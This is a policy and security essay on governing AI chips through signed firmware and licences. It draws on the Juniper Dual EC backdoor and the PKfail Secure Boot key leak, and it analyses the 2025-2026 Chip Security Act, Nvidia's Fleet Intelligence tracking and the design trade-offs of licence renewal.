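The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied both the algorithm and the constants in the standard. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that John Kelsey, who co-wrote the standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has confirmed this. The NSA told the standards committee that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". In October 2004, Kelsey asked about the constant Q. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a way of generating Q that would have made d much harder to know, and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly.

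The NSA therefore had the opportunity to keep d. Nobody has publicly proved that it did, or that it used d to read anyone's traffic. The strongest evidence of intent comes from classified memos leaked in 2013, which the *New York Times* said "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. Bernstein and colleagues regard this as a deliberate campaign. When NIST removed the algorithm from its standard, it mentioned only concerns that the algorithm "might contain a weakness".

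Even if the NSA has d for the standard's Q, that number doesn't work on Juniper's firewalls, because Juniper used a different Q. The company has never explained how it generated its own. SecurityWeek reports that Juniper told members of Congress it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but would not name the customer. In Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), as quoted in PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*, former employees claimed that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the algorithm. The employees are unnamed and the Department of Defense declined to comment, so this remains an allegation.

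### One constant in Juniper's code

*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) and its shorter version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), reconstruct what happened by comparing dozens of releases of ScreenOS, the operating system of the NetScreen devices. Juniper introduced Dual EC in October 2008. It later claimed two protections, its own constant and a second generator that would process Dual EC's output before anyone saw it. The second generator never ran in the normal configuration, because its loop shared a counter with the code that ran Dual EC, and that code had already set the counter to its final value. A laboratory had certified the software for government use without noticing the error.

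The same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least about 26 bytes of one output to recover the state, so the old nonces would have been too short. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from the longer ones, but cannot tell from the firmware whether Juniper's engineers made these changes by accident or on purpose. Anyone who knew d for Juniper's constant could have decrypted some VPN traffic from 2008 onwards.

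Some time before August 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's constant Q in the source code. The intruder also changed the stored answer to a self-test, which runs the generator on a fixed input and would otherwise have failed. From then on, Juniper distributed the intruder's constant in its official releases. A separate change in an April 2013 release added a hidden password that gave full control of a device.

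On 17 December 2015, about 40 months after the first altered release, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. In October 2013 it had assured customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant, when the versions then current contained the intruder's. Customers could not have detected the change by testing the random numbers, because the numbers look equally random with either constant. Rebuilding the software elsewhere, which might have exposed the SolarWinds back door, would not have revealed the change either, because the altered constant was in the stored source code.

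To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device and installed a constant for which they knew d. They then decrypted individual VPN connections using only the recorded traffic of each. Some connections would have been safer, particularly those using an older protocol with a strong shared password.

Juniper's first fix restored its original Q. This shut out the intruder, but not anyone who might have known d for that Q. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

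Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible, and that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the intruder got into Juniper's network, but Dual EC made the back door easy to hide. To add a back door to a program without such a generator, an attacker would usually have to make much larger and more noticeable changes.

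Bloomberg, citing documents from Juniper's investigation, blamed the Chinese group APT5. The US government had published no assessment of who was responsible, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020) records that a spokesman for Wyden said in October 2020 that the NSA could not find its "lessons learned" document about the incident.

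### A test key in hundreds of models

The PKfail case involves Secure Boot, the start-up check on PCs. Each PC has a platform key, normally created by the PC's maker, that ranks above Microsoft's certificates. Anyone who holds the private half of this key can authorise changes to the certificates below it, and through them to the lists of trusted and forbidden programs.

Many PC makers start from firmware written by a specialist such as American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI included a test platform key so that its customers could try out the software. It expected them to replace the key before selling anything, but some didn't. The certificate had "DO NOT TRUST" in its name, but no automatic check prevented a maker from shipping it, according to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security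 flaws. The most widely used certificate expired in November 2021, yet makers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024.

The security company Binarly found the private half of that key in source code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. An employee of a firm that developed firmware for several PC makers had apparently posted it. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that only a four-character password protected the file. The code remained public for at least four months, and it took five months to delete all the copies other users had made. Binarly dates the leak to 2022 and its discovery of the key to 2024, but Ars Technica, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), says Binarly found the key in January 2023.

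An attacker would still need administrator-level access to a PC to use the key. He could then install software that runs before the operating system and might remain even if the operating system is reinstalled. CERT/CC's note describes this danger but reports no attack with the leaked key.

#### Counting the models

Binarly found 22 untrusted platform keys in its firmware collection, across almost 850 kinds of device. It lists 364 products with the leaked key, from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The lists for the five most common keys add up to 1,458 products, far more than 850, so some products probably appear more than once. Candid.Technology's *Pkfail flaw affects 972 devices 791 firmware* later put the total for all the keys at 972 models.

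Binarly also let people upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024) reports in *PKfail Two Months Later* that 791 of 10,095 files (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. (Pagani gives 8.5%, apparently from dividing by the number of safe files instead of the total.) The leaked key was the most common, appearing in 230 files. The affected machines included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. People who upload firmware may already suspect a problem, so the percentage doesn't show what share of PCs in use was affected.

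The industry had known about the practice since 2016, when the practice received an official vulnerability number. The number of affected firmware releases fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again. In 2019 a service that distributes firmware for Linux began searching files for phrases such as "DO NOT TRUST", but the search missed compressed keys.

#### Replacing the key

The platform key is in rewritable memory, so makers could replace it with a firmware update. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool that let administrators replace it themselves. Supermicro said its latest firmware was unaffected, while Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. In January 2025, CERT/CC still listed an unknown status for nine of the 15 companies it had contacted.

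Dell had partly protected itself before the disclosure. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* describes some Dell product lines whose firmware automatically replaced AMI's values with Dell's own. Other Dell products, including one desktop model, lacked this step.

### How far one break-in spreads

Neither the Juniper intruder nor the finder of AMI's key had to break open a customer's device. The devices contained only the public half of a key, and whoever had the private half or could change the code could control them. An AI chip could also contain secrets of its own, and the damage from breaking into one chip would then depend on how the designers distribute those secrets.

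| Arrangement | What an attacker gains from one device | What an attacker gains from the authority |
|---|---|---|
| One secret shared by all devices | The secret of the whole estate | The secret of the whole estate |
| One authority key that all devices trust | Control of that device, and a key that was already public | The power to sign for the whole estate |
| A separate secret in each device, plus an authority key | Control of that device and the ability to imitate it | The power to sign for the whole estate and to certify devices that don't exist |

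Storing the same secret in every chip is the most dangerous arrangement when users may be attackers. An attacker can buy a few chips, ruin most of them in a laboratory and still succeed by extracting the secret from the last one. The attacker can then forge attestation reports from every chip if the secret is used to sign them, or write licences for every chip if it is used to check them.

The difference is large even when each chip is hard to break. Suppose there are 100,000 chips, and each independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that someone extracts its secret. With separate secrets, an average of one chip a year is compromised. With a shared secret, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one extraction exposes all 100,000:

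1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

Giving each chip its own secret helps most against physical attacks, because the attacker has to repeat the delicate work on every chip. It protects less against design flaws, because an attacker who studies one chip may find a flaw that software can exploit on all of them, whatever their secrets are.

A middle course is to use one key for each product line or batch. Binarly found the same test key in gaming laptops and server motherboards, so one leak affected both. Separate keys would have limited the damage if the makers had also stored them separately, because a single breach can expose every key kept in the same place.

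#### When the authority is captured

A chip's own secret lets other people check which chip they are dealing with, but it doesn't help the chip check whether an order is legitimate. A chip with a unique secret will still accept firmware signed with a stolen authority key. Making each licence valid for only one chip doesn't stop the thief either, because his computer can sign a separate licence for every chip on the list.

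Device secrets can still help people detect the theft through attestation, as long as the thief cannot add his false firmware to the list of approved versions. The list would have to be kept by different people from those who sign firmware, and someone would have to request the attestation reports. Attestation would not have caught the Juniper change, because the altered constant was in an official release whose hash would have been on the list.

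### Open designs and the people who review them

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for weaknesses, and they found one in Dual EC. Two researchers at the company Certicom had discovered the possible back door by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it to the US standards body ANSI that year. NIST still published the standard with the NSA's constants in June 2006. It could instead have recommended a new Q, generated by a method anyone could repeat, which would have left no reason to think anyone had d.

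The number of organisations behind a standard can be misleading, too. NIST, ANSI and the international body ISO all adopted Dual EC, but Bernstein and colleagues show that they didn't review it independently. In 2003, an ISO draft without Dual EC won approval from 19 of the 24 countries that voted. The United States objected to the entire document and supplied 153 pages of replacement text that included Dual EC with the NSA's constants. ISO adopted it two years later. At NIST, Kelsey wrote in a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from others, including "one of the NSA guys". FlexHEG approvers who relied on one state's experts would be in much the same position.

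Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states should review the design together and require a reason for every choice. A question like Kelsey's about Q would then need a satisfactory answer before anyone signed. They also point to open projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, which governments could fund more heavily. They are less confident about protective enclosures, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography and engineers have fewer ways to prove that a design is sound. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so they would also have inspectors oversee production.

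Buyers are more suspicious of closed designs because they can examine less of them, which is part of the difficulty in the dispute over Chinese claims about Nvidia's chips. But code needs to be readable as well as accessible. Several experienced researchers overlooked the shared counter in Juniper's generator even though they knew the generator probably contained a mistake.

### Buying from several suppliers

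A data centre with chips from two manufacturers can keep half of them running if a flaw stops the other half, but only if the manufacturers don't share the flawed component. The seven makers whose products contained the leaked AMI key competed with one another, but all of them had used AMI's firmware. A buyer who chose Dell servers and Lenovo laptops to spread the risk might have ended up with the same test key in both. Pagani also traced 61 of the uploaded files to a test key from Insyde and four to one from Phoenix, both competitors of AMI.

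Having several suppliers can make rules harder to enforce, because a smuggler who wants unrestricted computing power needs to defeat only the weakest make of chip. If each of two makes has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw he can use, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. Using several suppliers reduces the risk of losing every chip at once but increases the risk that some chips can be used outside the rules.

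### Two processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie also propose that two rival blocs each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that both processors go into the same device. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

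Some part of the device has to compare the outputs, and both blocs must be able to trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures made by different blocs. They expect the duplication to raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They leave the technical details to others.

The arrangement works like a 2-of-2 quorum and has the same drawback. Suppose each processor independently has a 2% chance of containing a back door that an attacker can use. The attacker needs a back door in both processors to get round the rules, so the chance of that falls from 2% with a single processor to 0.04%. But a back door in either one is enough to create a mismatch and lock the device, and the chance of that rises from 2% to almost 4%. Each bloc might therefore have a way to stop the other's chips. An innocent difference between the two processors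 could also lock the device.

Random numbers need a different method, because two independent generators will never match. Each processor could fix its own number before it can see the other's, and the two numbers could then be combined. An attacker who could predict only one of them would still not know the result. If a Juniper firewall had combined Dual EC with a sound second generator in this way, knowing d would not have been enough to predict the combined output.

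Two processors do not protect against a flaw in the specification they share. If the specification required Dual EC with the same Q in both, anyone who had d could predict the output of both generators, even if each bloc had built its processor without error. Two processors also do not protect against a captured signing authority, because both would accept a ruleset with the right signatures.

Aarne and Petrie mention another division of labour, in which each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips and so wants them to be as strong as possible. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because a bloc could secretly build in a way to restrict its rival's chips.

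### Root keys that can be replaced

If someone steals the key at the top of a system, the only lasting fix is to replace the key. That was impossible with Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before Secure Boot begins. After private Boot Guard keys leaked, existing machines stayed vulnerable because their hardware holds a hash of the key in fuses, according to slides from the UEFI Forum (2025). The hard-wired key in Petrie's security blocks would have the same problem.

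Being able to replace a root key is as valuable as having the key. The Juniper intruder could change the code, so he didn't need the original secret value d and simply replaced the public constant with one of his own. On a PC, the private half of the platform key can be used to authorise a replacement platform key, so someone with the leaked AMI key and access to a machine could install a new key before the owner did.

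PC owners could repair PKfail themselves because Secure Boot is meant to protect them. An AI chip that enforces rules on its owner cannot let the owner choose a new root key, so the authority has to control the key's replacement. The authority could give each chip a second public key, the recovery key, used only to approve a new root key. The approvers could keep the matching private key offline, like TUF's root keys, and require a larger quorum for it than for ordinary signatures. Someone who stole the ordinary key could then sign false rules for a while but could not stop the approvers from replacing it.

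A thief with the recovery key could install his own root key on every chip he could reach, making the recovery key the most attractive target in the system. The approvers would rarely need it, so it would be easier to guard than a key in daily use, but its loss would also be more likely to go unnoticed. If each replacement used up a one-time slot in the chip's fuses, a thief could use up all the slots and leave the chip permanently with a key of his choice. A 30-day delay like the one for DNS root keys would help against such a thief, but would also leave a stolen ordinary key in use for 30 more days.

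The new key also needs a public record of its origin. In its first repair, Juniper replaced an intruder's constant with one whose history the company would not explain. A witnessed ceremony like ICANN's would at least show who generated the key and how.

A new key also doesn't stop devices from accepting defective programs signed under another key they still trust. *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (Ars Technica, July 2026) reported that the security firm ESET had found 11 old start-up programs that were known to be defective but still had a valid Microsoft signature. Even a novice could use them to get round Secure Boot without stealing a key. A chip authority would therefore have to revoke its own defective firmware as well as its stolen keys.

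## Washington, Beijing and control of Nvidia's chips, 2025–2026

Nvidia signs the firmware on its chips, so governments have reason to ask what else it could make the chips do and who could order it to. In 2025 American lawmakers began pressing for a way to locate the chips after export, and Chinese regulators asked whether they contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it could stop a chip remotely and resisted compulsory tracking, but in November 2026 it decided to require tracking for some foreign customers itself.

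### A bill to find exported chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga and seven other representatives from both parties, including Foster, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Export licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have had a year to study further controls, including checks on a chip's workload and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. It would have had to require any controls it judged appropriate within two years. The study could have led to a kill switch, though the bill did not mention one.

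The best-known method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explaining it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip proves its identity in a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km round trip, so the chip is within 750 km. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

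IAPS estimated that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, a *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Huang had said earlier that year there was no evidence of any diversion.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

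### Beijing's question and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door. According to TRT World, the regulator was concerned about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems.

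Nvidia replied on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have back doors or kill switches. Citing the Clipper chip, he argued that a permanent control built into hardware would give hackers a target and that nobody could guarantee only the right people would use it. He also rejected a comparison with remotely locating or erasing a phone, because those functions are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

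The single-point-of-failure argument is sound, as the Juniper intruder's takeover of a suspected back door suggests. But in its statement, Nvidia treated a secret back door and a publicly known control as much the same. Buyers can examine a disclosed licence check, decide whether to accept it and plan for its failure. Transformer notes that measuring a chip's distance requires neither a back door nor a kill switch.

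Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter for Beijing either, because the company had a commercial interest in making it and outsiders cannot read most of the firmware. Even if accurate, the denial covered only the chips as they were that summer. Nvidia could later sign firmware with a new function, and an American court or agency might order it to. The Chinese regulator had its own interests too, since doubts about Nvidia's chips help China's domestic chipmakers.

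### Tracking software that customers could decline

In December 2025 Nvidia presented the monitoring software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers, and the program sends data about the chips' temperature, workload and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. According to TRT World, the software can also estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs.

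Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, stresses that the program only monitors chips and cannot disable them or change how they work. Customers can inspect its source code. Owners decided whether to use the program, which made it consistent with the August statement but a weak defence against smuggling, since a smuggler could leave it off.

The software became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support its cryptographic check of a chip's identity. An auditor of a Hopper chip, such as the H100, would rely more on data that the owner's server has passed on.

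### The committee's vote and the industry's objection

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Asianet Newsable traces the bill to concerns raised by a congressional report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its use of Nvidia chips.

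A criminal case brought the same month gave lawmakers another example. Prosecutors alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought servers worth about $2.5 billion and that some $510 million of equipment had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the accused allegedly used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, inspectors need to verify the identity of each chip, not just count the machines in a data centre.

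The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, according to Infobae, that Nvidia representatives had said in technical talks that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of controlled American products "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity China already had.

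These positions can be reconciled, since engineers may be able to locate a chip while the industry still objects to the cost, the loss of customers and the liability for wrong results. But the claim that tracking was unworkable became harder to defend in November 2026, when Nvidia decided to require some foreign customers to use its own free tracking software for government audits.

### From an option to a condition

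By 6 November 2026 Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that use was otherwise voluntary, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

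Pressure on Nvidia increased that month with new reports about its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Standard, the Commerce Department said on 17 November it would restrict advanced chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced a wider requirement under which some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips and locations for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, though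 that figure doesn't measure how many smuggled chips it has found.

Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. The software still cannot stop a chip. But the August 2025 statement had defended phone tracking on the grounds that the owner chooses it, and these customers must now accept tracking to do business with Nvidia.

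### What the Act would require

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put it into the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version of the bill in July, but both chambers still had to pass the final compromise and send it to President Trump. The Act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but passage was not certain, since Nvidia's lobbying had helped to remove another chip measure from the annual defence bill in 2025.

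The negotiators had not yet published their text. Eastland's sources said that the chip measures had changed little, so the best guide is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga submitted on 28 June. It would work as follows:

- Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce would recommend suitable mechanisms to Congress. It would propose regulations within 270 days and make them final within a year.
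- After that, advanced data-centre chips sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". This means any country under a US arms embargo, or any other that Commerce adds.
- The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a sworn inventory from a trusted company, a location check by signal delay or another method that Commerce accepted. It could differ by region and by company.
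- Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the information.
- Within two years, Commerce would assess possible improvements. It could make them compulsory up to two years after that.

A chip could therefore comply with the law without new electronics, as long as an acceptable auditor counted it. The text also rules out reading the Act as an instruction to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

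The Act also says that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This is weaker than a ban, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law.

The June text is milder than the May 2025 bill in other ways. It drops the study of how to change illegally acquired chips, and Commerce "may", rather than "shall", impose later improvements. The report of a failed location check is now optional, whereas the final rule had to include one under the committee's March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

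Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too slow and objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also wants the location record to be compulsory, partly because it might help verify a future treaty.

### Locating a chip and licensing it

According to Infobae, the Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The reported outline does not specify who would sign these licences, how long they would last or whether an owner could contest a refusal.

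A location authority learns things about a chip, while a licensing authority can also withhold something the chip needs. The difference shows most clearly when something goes wrong:

| Event | Chip that reports its location | Chip that needs an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The authority decides against an owner | It can investigate, impose penalties or block future sales | The owner's chips stop when their licences run out |
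| The authority's servers fail | Its records go out of date | Chips stop if the failure outlasts their licences |
| Someone steals the signing keys | The thief can falsify location records | The thief can license smuggled chips |
| The owner disconnects a chip | The chip keeps working out of sight | The chip works until its licence runs out |

The last row shows why some lawmakers want licences. Location checks catch a smuggler only if someone notices that a chip has disappeared and then finds it.

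A wrong location result does much more damage if it blocks a chip's licence than if it prompts an inspection. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in China, and the location check flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the others because of slow networks or broken equipment. It would flag 900 chips in China and 1,980 chips elsewhere, so only 31% of the flagged chips would be in China. The list would still be useful to an inspector, but if a computer refused licences to every chip on it, more than two-thirds of the chips it stopped would belong to honest owners.

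Location tracking can still make licensing easier to introduce, because an authority that has a list of chips and their owners, and can verify each chip's identity, has much of what it needs to issue licences. Petrie's firmware design would then require only an update containing the licence check. A buyer who accepts tracking today may reasonably worry about what the next update will contain, even if the Act itself gives no power to stop a chip.

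Neither approach determines who is using the chip's computing power. For example, a Chinese company can rent time on chips that never leave Malaysia. Congress was considering separate measures on remote access, and new Commerce Department rules on it took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Nayara Energy and power by legal order

A signing authority's own government can take control of it by giving it an order, without theft or deception. A case from July 2025 shows that a supplier may cut off a customer even without a direct order.

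The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July. Four days later Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, including its email and Teams messaging. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the European sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled, and said that it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running.

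No public evidence shows that a government told Microsoft to cut off this customer in India. The company apparently did so as a precaution against a legal risk in Europe. A chip authority's lawyers might be similarly cautious, because the authority could face penalties for signing a licence that breached sanctions, but perhaps none for wrongly refusing one.

The interruption lasted about eight days. If Nayara had depended on chips with 30-day licences renewed weekly, its chips would have had at least 23 days left when the refusals began, enough to keep running throughout. Under Petrie's later design, any chip that lost power during those eight days would have stopped working until the authority began issuing licences again. A long enough licence can therefore give a court time to act before the chips stop. Nayara could also go to court in its own country, and its supplier had a large business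 in India to protect. A small cloud company in a country where the signing authority has no office would have much less leverage.

Governments could also order an authority to sign. An intelligence service might want licences for chips that officially don't exist, or firmware that extracts a customer's data. The order could be secret, and the signature would be genuine. Locked safes and hardware security modules would not protect against this, because the authorised staff would use the key themselves.

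Spreading the keys across countries gives some protection because no single government could then order enough signatures. But, as with Petrie's firmware design, this helps little if one American company still signs the firmware.

### What would make such power legitimate

The June text excludes chips inside the United States, so every data centre subject to the Act would be abroad, and the people most affected by American tracking would have no vote on it. Foreign owners might still accept the tracking if it gave them better access to chips. Under the bill, Commerce would consider looser export controls for countries whose chips have approved mechanisms, but it would only have to make recommendations, so a buyer might accept the tracking and never receive larger shipments.

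Buyers also have some power to refuse tracked chips. Transformer reports that the industry fears compulsory tracking could drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though in September 2025 Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Most cloud companies probably have to choose between tracked Nvidia chips and much weaker alternatives.

#### A legal basis and a limited purpose

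Nvidia's own tracking requirement depends on its power to choose its customers. The Act would provide a firmer basis for tracking, with published regulations and duties set by Congress. But a law that authorises location checks should not be interpreted to authorise shutdowns. The Act would protect buyers better if it prohibited Commerce from using any of its powers to require a kill switch unless Congress passed a new law.

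The purpose also needs limits. The May 2025 bill would have allowed extra mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce considered appropriate. The June text drops this phrase but still lists American "technology leadership" among the aims of later improvements. Under a licensing law with such an aim, officials could refuse licences to a foreign company because it was a strong competitor. Commerce could also add countries to the destinations of concern. With location checks, that would mainly affect where chips may go in future, but with licences it could disable chips that a buyer had imported lawfully years earlier.

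These promises would be easier to believe if the key that verifies locations were separate from every key that can change firmware. Someone ordered to misuse the location system would then be unable to use it to stop a chip.

#### Notice and appeal

The June text would require public consultation on the regulations and calls for Commerce to work out how to apply them in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws. Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 days before waiving the Act's requirements. Companies would get reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before having to report it. But no provision entitles the owner of a suspected chip to a warning, access to the evidence or a hearing.

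Routes of appeal would be narrow too. The text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions under that law from the statutory rules on public notice and judicial review. An owner might still bring a constitutional claim, but that is difficult for a company abroad. This gap is serious even if officials can only locate chips, because a suspected owner may lose access to new ones. It would be far worse if officials could also refuse operating licences.

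The authority could tell an owner at once that it has refused a new licence, and why, without helping smugglers much, because the chip would still stop when its current licence expired. An appeal would have to finish before then to keep an honest owner's chips running. If the licence has 30 days left and the appeal takes 60, the chips stand idle for 30 days before the owner wins. To prevent this, the authority could issue weekly licences during the appeal to any owner who lets inspectors verify the chips in person. Honest owners would gladly accept that condition, which anyone who had sent the chips to China could not meet.

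#### A foreign share in decisions

The Act would leave the decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consult other American departments and industry. A country hosting large data centres might want at least its own copy of the audit records and a right to challenge a finding. Malaysia, for example, could send its own inspector to check whether a chip was really missing. If chips needed licences, an appeal panel could include members from host countries, so that the government that suspected an owner would not judge the case alone.

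Giving a host country a veto over refusals would provide more protection, but a government that profited from smuggling could use the veto to shield the smugglers. A right to a quick, independent hearing is less open to this abuse, because the host must produce evidence instead of just refusing to agree.

The joint signatures proposed for flexHEG could give China control over new rules, but American export controls are meant to deny China the most advanced chips. Washington would not let Beijing veto those controls, and Beijing has little reason to trust a licence system built to enforce them. The two governments could share a signing authority only for rules that both wanted to keep, such as a common limit on dangerous training runs, and they would have to separate that authority from the export dispute.

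## A worked example: one million chips under a five-member authority

Imagine that five governments share a signing authority over one million AI chips. The estate is hypothetical and its numbers are assumptions:

- Each chip needs a licence that lasts 30 days. It gets a new one every 10 days, which replaces the old one.
- Renewal dates fall evenly across the calendar, so 100,000 chips renew each day.
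- Any three of the five key holders can renew licences. Changing the firmware or the rules takes four.
- Firmware and rules have no expiry date of their own.
- A chip stops when its licence runs out.

A million chips is a realistic number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic probably more than a million. The number of chips can be much lower, because newer chips are faster. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Since an authority licenses chips, it would need fewer licences for the same computing power as owners replaced old models.

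Even so, 100,000 renewals a day is more than one a second, so at least three members would need computers that sign automatically.

### Renewals stop

Suppose a fault stops all renewals. Chips that renewed just before the fault have 30 days left on their licences, and chips that were about to renew have 20. No chip stops before day 20. After that, 100,000 stop each day until the last ones stop on day 30. If the authority recovers on day 23, 300,000 chips will have stopped, for an average of a day and a half each. The loss is 450,000 chip-days, less than half a day's work for all one million chips.

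If chips renewed only when their licences expired, about 33,000 would stop every day from the start, and 100,000 would be idle within three days. The authority would also get less warning, because with early renewal 100,000 requests fail on the first day, while every chip still has almost three weeks left.

This is the trade-off described earlier for early renewal. If a licence lasts L days and chips renew every r days, every chip survives an outage of L − r days, but an owner who is refused renewal can run a chip for up to L days after its last renewal.

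Early renewal lengthens the average time left, but not that maximum. If the decision comes at a random moment, the chip has L − r/2 days left on average. That is 15 days if chips renew only at expiry and 25 days in the example. The ten extra days could matter, because a million H100s could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. An owner with a few per cent of those chips might have enough for one such run.

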